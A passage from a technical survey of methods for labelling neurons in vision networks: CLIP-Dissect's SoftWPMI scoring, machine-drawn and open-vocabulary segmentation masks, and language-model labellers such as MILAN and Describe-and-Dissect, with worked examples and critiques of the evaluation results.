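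Their likely explanation is that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the 50 images of its class and 1 on the other 49,950, and CLIP's score for the class name is 0.3 on those 50 images and 0.2 on the rest. Cosine similarity depends on activation times score, summed over all images. The 50 relevant images contribute 50 × 10 × 0.3 = 150, and the others contribute 49,950 × 1 × 0.2 = 9,990. Over 98% of the total therefore comes from images unrelated to the neuron's concept.

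SoftWPMI, short for "soft weighted pointwise mutual information", uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. The derivation starts by assuming we know the set B of images showing whatever the neuron stands for. For each image x, we convert CLIP's scores into probabilities p(t | x) that add up to 1 over all concepts t. The probability that t describes every image in B is then the product of p(t | x) over all images x in B.

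We don't know B, so each image gets a weight w(x), the assumed probability that it belongs to B. The weight falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. An image inside B multiplies the product by p(t | x), while an image outside B leaves it unchanged, which is the same as multiplying by 1. On average, the image therefore multiplies the product by

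w(x) × p(t | x) + (1 − w(x)) × 1 = 1 − w(x)(1 − p(t | x))

Multiplying these factors over all images gives the fit of concept t to neuron k:

F_k(t) = Π [1 − w_k(x)(1 − p(t | x))]

The weights determine how much a mismatch lowers the fit, even though they are almost equal. An image that doesn't show the concept at all multiplies the fit by 0.002 if it ranks first and by 0.03 if it ranks 100th. Without the weights, it would multiply the fit by zero, so a single odd image could rule out the right label.

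A concept may also fit well simply because it fits everything. The word "animal" might suit the top images of half the neurons in a layer. SoftWPMI therefore subtracts a penalty:

score_k(t) = log F_k(t) − λ log [average of F_j(t) over all neurons j in the layer]

Oikarinen and Weng use λ = 1, which makes the score the logarithm of how many times better the concept fits this neuron than it fits the average neuron in the layer.

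Here is a small example with three images and a concept set of two words.

| Image | Weight | p("zebra") | p("animal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, close up | 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Zebra, far away | 0.984 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 0.970 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fit of "zebra" is 0.601 × 0.508 × 0.127 = 0.039, and the fit of "animal" is 0.401 × 0.508 × 0.903 = 0.184. Suppose the average fit over the layer is 0.005 for "zebra" and 0.1 for "animal". Then "zebra" fits this neuron 7.8 times as well as average, and "animal" only 1.8 times. The scores are 2.05 and 0.61, so the label is "zebra", even though "animal" has the higher fit. Real scores are much smaller, usually around 0.2, partly because thousands of concepts share each image's probability.

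Because of the penalty, a neuron's label depends on the other neurons in its layer. If many neurons in a layer responded to zebras, "zebra" would be heavily penalised, and some of those neurons might get a rarer word instead.

### Results on output neurons

CLIP-Dissect's 95.0% is higher than the 73% to 87% that INVERT reached on three other ImageNet networks with human labels for every image. The networks and the number of images differ, so this doesn't show that CLIP-Dissect is the better method, but it clearly lost little by not using human labels. Its task was easier because the concept set consisted of exactly the 1,000 right answers.

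Other concept sets usually don't contain the exact class name, so Oikarinen and Weng measured how close in meaning each label was to the class name. They used a language model to encode both as vectors and computed the similarity between them, which is 1 for identical texts. The results for the same ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Probing images | Concept set | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|
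| ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet validation | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 20,000 words | 0.37 |

Network Dissection, with Broden's images and concepts, scored 0.30. The concept set clearly matters most here, and a long list doesn't make up for missing the right names. Many ImageNet classes have names of two or more words, such as "sea lion", which a list of single words can't match exactly.

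Accuracy also depends on the probing images. With the ImageNet class names, it fell from 95.0% on ImageNet images to 70.5% on Broden's images and 46.2% on CIFAR-100. The soft weights helped most on these two harder sets. A version that treats a fixed set of 28 top images as definitely belonging to B reached 87.0% on ImageNet images but only 23.8% on CIFAR-100.

Another comparison between CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Of its 365 classes, 267 have names that appear in Broden, so both methods could choose the right answer from the same list, using the same images. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 155 of these 267 output neurons (58.05%), and Network Dissection named 117 (43.82%). This comparison is fairer than the ImageNet one between INVERT and Network Dissection, because where a neuron is active in the image matters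 less for scenes. Network Dissection also had Broden's human annotations, whereas CLIP-Dissect used only the images and concept names.

### Results on hidden neurons

Oikarinen and Weng had two people evaluate the labels for hidden neurons. They drew 50 random neurons from each of five layers in each of two networks, 500 in all, and showed the evaluators the ten images that most activated each neuron. The evaluators answered whether the label matched the images, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average was 0.655, which the paper summarises as a good match for 65.5% of neurons. But answering "maybe" for every neuron would have given 50%, so the share of clear successes is probably lower than 65.5%.

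The average was about 0.8 in the first layer, where many neurons detect colours, and 0.41 in one of the middle layers. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and directly contradicted each other on 2.4%.

A larger study with paid online raters was less encouraging. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree", and randomly chosen labels an average of 2.61. Careless raters may be part of the reason the gap is only about one point.

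Both studies tested the labels only on the images that activate each neuron most, which are also the images that produced the labels. The top 100 images make up less than 0.1% of the usual probing set of about 113,000. When Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking for their most interpretable neurons, the labels fitted images from the top 0.1% well but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%, especially when the label was an object rather than a colour. CLIP-Dissect's labels therefore describe an even smaller part of a neuron's behaviour than Network Dissection's.

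Oikarinen and Weng also ran a test that needed no human judgement. For each photograph, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of the images, compared with 3.4% when the labels came from Network Dissection. With 1,000 classes to choose from, 10.3% is far above chance, so the labels carry information about what the neurons do in the network. A much higher figure would be surprising, since the neuron that contributes most to the class "zebra" might well detect stripes or grass.

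### Naming dog breeds without any dogs

Using CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still gave the right breed to 46 of the 118 output neurons for dog breeds and the right species to 22 of the 59 for birds. It correctly labelled the neurons for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A method based on human labels can't do this, because it can't score a concept that no image contains.

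Random guessing among the breeds would get about one of the 118 right, so chance doesn't explain the success. The network and CLIP must both pick up faint resemblances. Some pictures without a heron look slightly more like a heron than others, and both models rank them similarly. This is useful for someone who can't collect images of every concept.

It is also a reason to distrust the labels. If "heron" can be the best label for a neuron whose top images show dolphins, the word comes from CLIP's associations rather than from anything a person could see in the images. Another 72 breed neurons got the wrong name, and the probing images could not have exposed the mistakes. We know about these errors only because output neurons have known classes. A hidden neuron with the same top images might respond to pale shapes against water, and "heron" would then be wrong.

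The failures that Oikarinen and Weng list for the early layers of a ResNet-152 fit this second reading. A neuron that probably detects stripes was labelled "zebra", and one that probably detects blue was labelled "underwater". Human annotators also made the "underwater" mistake, so it is not unique to CLIP. In the worst case, the method completely missed a neuron for plain white backgrounds because CLIP is not very sensitive to backgrounds. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcut features.

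The dog-breed result is evidence that CLIP's scores carry a lot of information, but it doesn't justify accepting a label for something that none of the probing images show. It is safer to treat such a label as a guess, add images of the concept and check whether the neuron responds to them.

### A second opaque model

Bykov and colleagues object to CLIP-Dissect's whole approach because it explains one neural network with another that may be just as hard to understand. When a label looks odd, the cause could be the neuron or CLIP. For instance, CLIP learned to read printed text as a by-product of its training, so a word on a sign may raise that word's score whatever else the picture shows. With INVERT, anyone who doubts a label can look at the images that annotators marked with the concept.

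Oikarinen and Weng argue that their method does not depend on CLIP in particular, so swapping in a better image-text model improves the labels. Network Dissection, by contrast, improves only if someone collects new annotations.

Researchers have since swapped in other image-text models. According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Oikarinen and Weng themselves moved to SigLIP, a later model of the same type, to estimate whether a concept is present in an image. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses newer CLIP models for photographs and the specialised WhyLesion-CLIP for skin lesions.

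The reply answers the worry about accuracy but not the one about opacity, because a better helper is still a neural network. It may also repeat the errors of earlier helpers. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, a dataset behind OpenCLIP, the open-source copies of CLIP. If CLIP and OpenCLIP give a neuron the same label, this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they may share the same associations. Disagreement between two helpers is more informative, since at least one of them must be misleading.

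*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* gives formal guarantees that limit how far a neuron's measured match with a concept can differ from its true match because of the choice of probing images. The guarantees take the function that detects the concept as given, so they don't account for its errors either. If that function is an image-text model, they cover the neuron's match with the model's output for "dog", including any errors in that output.

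Another option is to interpret the image-text model itself. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedSAE* for MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, and found that these features came closer to representing one concept each. But they used another model, MedGEMMA, to name the features, and it would need interpreting in turn.

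The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on how the labels are used. In an overview of a thousand neurons, a few labels that reflect CLIP more than the network are acceptable. If the claim is that a medical model relies on hospital markings, one such label could make it false, so a researcher should check that label against real images of the markings before reporting it.

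### Leaving neurons unlabelled

Like Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron its best-matching label, even when the match is poor. It labelled one neuron "music" that neither people nor any method could make sense of. Oikarinen and Weng used their 500 rated neurons to choose a score below which to discard labels. They chose 0.16, the lowest score above which the average rating reached 0.75. By this standard, 69.7% of the neurons in their ResNet-18 and 77.8% of those in their ResNet-50 have a usable label. However, the cut-off only roughly separates good labels from bad ones, because the labels it rejects still had an average rating of 0.53.

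A fixed cut-off also doesn't transfer well, since the scores depend on the concept set and the probing images. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) instead discarded every label that scored below its layer's average. It studied four vision transformers that had the same 12-layer design but were trained differently. The layer averages were between 0.17 and 0.21, and about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer kept their labels.

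A cut-off at the average always removes a large share of the labels, whether they are good or bad, so this doesn't mean that more than half of the neurons are uninterpretable. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this cut-off hides differences between models. With a fixed cut-off, the transformer DINOv2, whose scores were higher overall, would have kept more labels than the others.

A score above the cut-off doesn't prove that a label is right. The labels that pass include 1,450 different words, and about 14% of these are abstract terms, names or words that fit no category, such as "itinerary", "firefox" and "slashdot". Each of these groups accounts for under 5% of the labelled neurons, so they hardly affect the totals. In the 2026 comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect's labels were also less accurate on transformers than on convolutional networks.

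The labels are more useful for comparing layers. Colours dominate the first layers of all four transformers, textures and materials are common in the middle, and objects, animals and plants dominate towards the end. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons have the label "green", whereas labels in late layers usually occur once or twice. Convolutional networks show the same progression, but their early neurons can only respond to small patches of the image. A transformer's first layer has access to the whole image, so its design doesn't force it to start with colours.

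Dorszewski and colleagues have separate evidence that the pattern didn't come from CLIP, which supplied the labels. They ran each neuron's top images through a model that predicts how complex people find a picture, and predicted complexity generally rose from early layers to late ones.

They also retrained three of the transformers on new tasks. After training on microscope images of blood cells, the networks had fewer distinct labels, and more of them were colours and textures, as one would expect for cells. After training on 200 bird species, the share of labels for animals and plants rose only slightly.

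### Medical networks

Oikarinen and Weng warned that their method works only where CLIP does, and that it might fail on astronomical images, for example. Medical scans raise the same problem, and their masks are the most expensive because only specialists can draw them. An early adaptation, Mask-free Medical Model Interpretation (MAMMI), used an image-text model to label the neurons of a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. In its tests, MAMMI outperformed the earlier labelling methods without needing pixel-level masks.

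Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) did the same for breast X-rays in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They used Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports. With two radiologists, they compiled 763 concepts, of which 369 concern mammography and 394 are ordinary words, such as those for colours and objects. They counted a concept as learned if its score with at least one neuron reached the layer's average.

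In a convolutional network trained on mammograms, 298 concepts passed, including 65% of the mammography concepts but only 15% of the ordinary words. This difference is reassuring. After near-duplicates were removed, 54 mammography concepts were missing. Of these, 24 describe things seen on ultrasound or MRI, so their absence is also a good sign. Six others involve architectural distortion, a subtle finding that matters for diagnosis. The network may have failed to learn it, or the helper may have failed to recognise it, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

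The same ambiguity affects the study's main comparison, in which a network trained on mammograms matched more mammography concepts than one trained on ImageNet. Salahuddin and colleagues changed both the network and the helper. For the ImageNet network, the helper combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on medical writing, and neither had learned to match images with texts. Labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" may reflect this helper more than the network.

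Two neurons serve as examples of specialisation. For one, four of the five best concepts mention breast implants, and four of its five most activating images show implants. This is weak evidence because the probing set had only 84 images, half of them with implants, so five images drawn at random would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time. The researchers also counted all 84 as top images, which makes it hard to tell neurons apart by their scores.

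The other neuron's labels are more convincing. All five of its best concepts contain the word "calcification", and all five top images show calcifications, the small calcium deposits that radiologists look for in screening. But a radiologist confirmed only three of the five concepts. "Secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and nobody can recognise "stable calcification" from a single scan, because it means the deposits have not changed over time. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the match depends mostly on the keyword rather than the rest of the phrase.

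If so, the finer results are doubtful too. After further training to detect suspicious calcifications, the network matched more names for harmless kinds, such as "eggshell calcification", and no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. This could be a dangerous blind spot, or the matches could just have shifted among phrases that share a keyword. Finding out would require scans that radiologists have sorted by type of calcification, which is the kind of annotation the method was meant to avoid.

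## Labelling neurons from masks drawn by a segmentation model

INVERT, concept induction and CLIP-Dissect compare neurons with whole images, so they ignore where in the image a neuron is active. Another way to avoid outlining objects by hand is to use a segmentation model, which assigns an image's pixels to concepts. Its output can replace the hand-drawn masks in Network Dissection, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

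### A segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts

*GAN Dissection* (2018) used machine-drawn masks to label neurons in networks that generate images. Human masks were impractical there, because people would have to outline new pictures for every new network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also applied the idea to a classifier, a VGG-16 trained on the scene photographs of Places365.

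Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model trained on the human-drawn outlines in ADE20K. Together with a program for naming colours, it covered 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left and right halves of the objects. They kept the IoU score and its 0.04 cut-off, but treated the top 1% of a neuron's activations as active instead of the top 0.5%. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

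The segmentation model's masks had a mean IoU with human masks of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages weight rare and common concepts equally, so the masks for common objects may well be better. Even so, a neuron may have a low IoU with a concept because the mask is inaccurate, even if the neuron does respond to that concept.

Neuron 150's best match was "airplane", with an IoU of only 0.09. Another check used ImageNet photographs labelled by people, so it did not depend on the segmentation model. A threshold on the neuron's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A neuron can therefore be a fairly reliable detector even if its IoU with imperfect masks is modest.

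Bau and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons mattered to the classifier. The four neurons whose removal most damaged the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Setting the 20 most important neurons to zero lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing the 20 neurons that best matched "tree" reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. This was measured with the segmentation model over 10,000 pictures, which would be impractical to outline by hand.

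This approach still depends on human labelling, because people had to outline the objects in ADE20K before the segmentation model could learn them. They had to do this only once, and the trained model can label any number of new images. But the list of concepts is as fixed as Broden's. Adding a concept, such as the metal tokens on X-rays, means outlining many examples and retraining the segmentation model.

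### Masks for any concept the user can name

Open-vocabulary segmentation models loosen this restriction. They combine a segmentation model with an image-text model such as CLIP, so the user can ask for a concept by name even if the training data had no masks for it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses them to produce labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The procedure has five steps.

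1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts. Each list has its own level of detail, such as bird species in one and body parts in another, and no name may appear in two lists.
2. An open-vocabulary model, CAT-Seg in the main experiments, processes every probing image once per list and assigns each pixel the most likely concept on that list. A program turns the result into one mask per concept. With two lists, the same pixel can count as both "blue jay" and "wing".
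3. A clustering algorithm divides the neuron's activations into five ranges, from low to high. For each range, the active pixels are those whose activation lies within it.
4. A beam search looks for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with these active pixels, keeping the five best formulas at each step.
5. The user inspects the labels and can add or remove concepts. Only the lists that change need new masks.

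A search over all the lists together picks whichever level of detail fits best. Searching one list at a time can reveal more, because each formula holds only three concepts. Separate searches showed that one neuron in a bird classifier responded to certain species and colours of bird and also to specific body parts.

The last step can repair labels that are poor because the list lacks a concept. One neuron in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K's list has no such concept, and the label was "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the label and the IoU rose. They point out that the user corrects the list, not the label, so a suggested concept that fits the neuron badly will not enter the formula. This gives some protection against wishful thinking, although every added concept gives the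 search another chance of a lucky match.

### Activation ranges and MMESH

The ranges and the search method come from La Rosa and colleagues (2023). They divided the non-zero activations into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts each number in the group whose average is closest to it. They chose five because adding more groups mostly produced the same labels again, with lower scores.

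Not every range has a meaningful label. In a ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had default labels, the kind that the search also returns for untrained networks, such as a union of common colours. Almost none of the three higher ranges did. In a DenseNet-161 layer that allows negative outputs, default labels were most common in the middle range (95%), which contains the values near zero. Default labels are therefore a sign of activations near zero, which are not always the lowest.

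IoUs are comparable within a range but not between ranges, so they are a poor guide to which range has the best label. In the ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and only 0.09 in the highest. A union of colours covers much of every image, and so do weak activations, so the two overlap heavily regardless of what the neuron detects.

In the higher ranges, labels often became more specific as activation rose. One neuron responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings. Another had unrelated labels in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object with the strongest activations.

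Five searches per neuron would take too long if the program had to calculate the IoU of every candidate formula. As La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), explains, the slow part is multiplying matrices as large as the dataset. MMESH, short for "Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic", avoids most of these multiplications by first calculating the highest IoU that a formula could possibly have:

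highest possible IoU = Î / (M + Ŝ − Î)

Here M is the number of active pixels, Î is the largest possible overlap between the formula and the active pixels, and Ŝ is the smallest possible area of the formula's mask, each summed over all images. To estimate the areas, the program stores the smallest rectangle that encloses each concept in each image and the largest rectangle that fits inside it.

Suppose a neuron is active on 10 pixels. "Water" covers 20 pixels, 5 of them active, and "boat" covers 15, 3 of them active. The formula "water OR boat" can cover at most 5 + 3 = 8 active pixels. If the enclosing rectangles of the two concepts overlap by 5 pixels, the masks can't share more than 5, so together they cover at least 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. The formula's IoU is therefore at most 8/(10 + 30 − 8) = 0.25. If the five formulas in the beam all score 0.30 or more, the program can skip "water OR boat"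 without combining any masks.

For 100 neurons in the ResNet-18, this reduced the average number of formulas that needed a full calculation from 39,656 to 129. An estimate based only on the sizes of the concept masks reduced it to 23,602. MMESH never underestimates a formula's IoU, so the search still keeps every formula that the ordinary beam search would have kept. It doesn't correct the ordinary search's mistakes, which La Rosa and Gilpin measured with a search guaranteed to find the best formula.

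### Machine masks against human masks

To test whether machine masks lead to worse labels, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used the ADE20K validation images, which have human masks, and gave CAT-Seg the names of ADE20K's concepts. They also updated Bau and colleagues' approach with Mask2Former, a newer segmentation model limited to the concepts of its training set, COCO. The mean IoUs were as follows.

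| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary (Mask2Former) | Open vocabulary (CAT-Seg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The paper's main table gives 0.130 for CAT-Seg in the third range, but that row repeats the second range's figures by mistake. The 0.105 here comes from the fuller table in the paper's appendix.

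CAT-Seg has the highest score in the top range, where labels are most informative. Its lead of 0.009 over human masks is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.044 across neurons. The choice of model matters about as much. In the top range, three other open-vocabulary models scored between 0.075 and 0.082, but OpenSeed scored 0.064. This is almost the same score as the Mask2Former model, which has the same training set and type of image encoder as OpenSeed.

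However, each method's IoU measures agreement with its own masks. CAT-Seg's 0.079 means that the neurons' active regions match CAT-Seg's masks about as well as they match human ones. The labels could still be less accurate, because a neuron and a segmentation model can make the same mistake. Scoring both sets of labels against the human masks would test their accuracy more directly.

The more important case is a dataset without suitable human masks. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to classify bird species on the CUB dataset, drawing the labels from lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts. In the top range, CAT-Seg's masks gave a mean IoU of 0.077, compared with 0.029 for Mask2Former. Mask2Former's masks included no bird concept more specific than "bird". On average, its labels covered 67% of a neuron's active pixels, but the neuron was active on only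 3% of the pixels that fitted the label.

A method that needs human masks can't use the bird photographs, so for the comparison it was run on ADE20K's scenes instead. The method scored 0.052 in the top range and produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The neuron given that label probably responds to pool tables, but this hardly helps explain how the network recognises birds, so the choice of probing images can matter more than the quality of the masks.

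La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 online participants to rate labels for the top range, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), participants rated how many of a label's concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and were useful for the network's task (relevance).

| Network and masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
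|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human masks | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human masks on ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene network, the ratings for human and open-vocabulary masks did not differ significantly. For the bird network, the fixed vocabulary had the best alignment because "bird" is true of every photograph. The open vocabulary had high relevance partly because its lists consisted largely of words for describing birds.

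The study was also small, with 60 questions per network divided among three methods and three kinds of rating, so each average seems to come from only about seven neurons. The methods were rated on different neurons, so a higher rating could reflect an easier set of neurons rather than a better method.

### Why the labels differ

Human and machine masks can produce different labels even when the scores are similar. On ADE20K, the two sets of labels shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some of the differences are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such errors easy to spot by looking at the images.

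Differences in the level of detail are more common. For one neuron, human masks led to "CD player" and machine masks to "video player", probably for the same kind of device. To count such cases, La Rosa and Gilpin looked for a more general word in WordNet that covered both labels. They found one for 4% of all concepts. For another 8%, there was no such word, but the two labels appeared together in over three quarters of the relevant images, often because the boundary differed between human and machine masks, as with mountain and hill.

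A further 17% appeared together in more than half of the images, and 19% did so rarely or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these two groups to gaps in the list. A neuron may respond to a visual pattern that the list doesn't name, so each set of masks leads to a different poor substitute. That is plausible, but when two labels rarely apply to the same images, one may also be wrong. Anyone using machine masks should look at the images behind such a label before relying on it.

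### When every pixel must have a name

CAT-Seg assigns each pixel the most likely concept from the list, even if none fits. Listing a concept that is absent from an image does no harm if another concept on the list describes the pixels better. But if the list contains only "cat", "sofa" and "lamp", and the photograph shows a dog on a sofa, CAT-Seg will probably label the dog's pixels "cat". If this happens often, a neuron for dogs will have a high IoU with "cat", with no sign in the score that the label is wrong.

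On Pascal VOC, a dataset that covers only 20 kinds of object, CAT-Seg's masks gave a mean IoU of 0.051 in the top range for 50 neurons of the scene network, compared with 0.077 for human masks. In the lowest range, CAT-Seg's masks gave the higher mean, 0.189 compared with 0.077. This is probably because people left most of each photograph unlabelled, while CAT-Seg spread the few available names over much larger areas.

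La Rosa and Gilpin reduce the problem by adding "background" and "other" to each list and discarding the masks for these words. This works only if the segmentation model has learned to use such words. More specific names, such as "bird's wing" instead of "wing", also help. A list shouldn't contain both "animal" and "cat", because the model would have to choose between two correct answers.

A very long list of concepts would run into memory limits, because the segmentation model produces a score for every concept at every pixel. A single 512 by 512 pixel image with 10,000 concepts would require 2.6 billion scores, or about 10 gigabytes at the usual precision. CLIP-Dissect can use 20,000 words because it stores only one score per word for each image.

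Newer promptable models avoid the forced choice because each concept has its own prompt, so a pixel can have several names or none. *SAM 3* (Carion et al., 2026) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. A separate part of the model estimates whether the concept is in the image. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) uses this estimate to give a concept an empty mask when no object scores at least 0.20.

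SAM 3 could replace CAT-Seg in the second step of the procedure, but it has weaknesses that matter for labelling neurons. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) found that SAM 3 occasionally draws masks on unrelated photographs and even on blank or noisy images. It also missed some medically important regions that were subtle or hard to describe in a short phrase. SAM 3's developers recommend training it further for specialised fields.

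Whether SAM 3 detects a concept also depends on what kind of concept it is. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that the model accepted prompts about an object's identity or about light on most images, but prompts about context or structure on almost none. Its internal maps contained more of these concepts than its detections showed, so part of the problem is how it decides that a concept is present. For now, an empty mask for a pattern or a setting is weak evidence that the image lacks it.

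It is sensible to test the segmentation model before using it to label neurons. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) does this by giving a model the right name for an object and then a misleading one. The model should outline the object when given the right name and reject the misleading one. If it draws the same mask for both, an IoU with that mask can't show which name fits the neuron.

### What location adds

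Masks can separate concepts that always occur in the same images but in different places, such as cows and the grass they stand on, which AUC can't do. However, the location of an activation doesn't prove what caused it, because each cell of an activation map depends on a larger area of the image than the one it covers. A cell over the cow may be responding partly to the grass around it. Masks also can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels in all the probing images, such as "cow" and "brown" if every cow is brown and nothing else is.

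Small objects are another difficulty, because activation maps are coarse. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one cell of a 7-by-7 map covers 1,024 pixels. If a neuron responds perfectly to a metal token of 20 by 20 pixels and only one cell is active, the IoU is at most 400/1,024, or 0.39. Smoothing the map or spreading the response over two cells lowers the IoU further. A low IoU is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a small shortcut feature.

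Spatial matching doesn't apply to neurons that give only one number per image, and it is of little use for properties of the whole image, such as the overall contrast of an X-ray. It can be applied to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, because a transformer has a vector for each patch of the image, and the values of one coordinate across all patches form a map. The values of a feature that a sparse autoencoder extracts from these vectors also form a map.

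Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied sparse autoencoder features in the transformer DINOv2. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often split one object among several features and left holes in each feature's map, so such a feature can have a low IoU even when its label is right. Their version, which encourages neighbouring patches to share features, produced maps that better matched concepts and image regions.

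Image regions can also help label features when the user has no list of concepts. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) automatically groups image patches into clusters and uses IoU to find the images in which a feature's active patches best match a cluster. It then passes only the matching patches to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to interpret the feature.

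## Letting a language model propose the labels

The methods described so far mostly choose a label from a list, and even a list of 20,000 words may not contain the right one. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that is active on grass only when animals are nearby. No single word describes that pattern, but a program that writes its own labels could describe it.

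### MILAN and FALCON

Hernandez and colleagues' own method, MILAN, learned to write labels from human examples. They took 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and found the 15 images that most activated each one. Three people per neuron then described what the active regions had in common. Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. The first estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would use the words d for a set of image regions E. The second estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron. For a new neuron, MILAN looks for the description with the highest

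score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

with λ = 0.2. The second term penalises stock phrases that people use for many neurons, much as CLIP-Dissect penalises words that fit a whole layer.

MILAN could name things missing from Broden's labels, such as splashes of water. It did worse on images unlike its training data, where it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes or gave generic descriptions like "similar color patterns". Using it in a new field may therefore require new human descriptions, a limitation that *CoSy* also points out.

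The human descriptions are a poor standard. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared them with labels from several methods, and found that labelling every neuron "depictions" would have matched the descriptions better than any of the methods did. They suspect that the annotators disagreed with each other too much.

FALCON, which Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, uses existing captions instead of collecting new ones. It crops the images that most activate the neuron to their active regions, uses CLIP to match the crops with captions from a large web collection, and ranks the words that the captions share. It also looks at similar images that barely activate the neuron, to help rule out words that fit both groups. The output is a few separate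 words, and the cropping can hide a concept that fills the whole image.

### Describe-and-Dissect

By 2024, general-purpose models could write the descriptions without special training. Describe-and-Dissect, a five-step procedure by Bai and colleagues, combines three of them: the image captioner BLIP, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion.

1. Find the images that activate the neuron most, cut out their most active regions, and add these crops to the probing dataset. Then select the top images again, so that they can include both crops and whole photographs.
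2. Caption each of these images with BLIP.
3. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo simplify the captions and summarise what most of them have in common, in one to five words. This produces five candidate labels.
4. Generate ten images for each candidate, run all 50 through the network, and rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron.
5. Score the candidates and keep the best.

To score a candidate, the program averages the squared ranks of the candidate's five best-ranked images. For example, ranks of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 give (1 + 4 + 16 + 25 + 64)/5 = 22. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0 for the last. The program then multiplies each candidate's points by the CLIP similarity between its images and the neuron's original top images.

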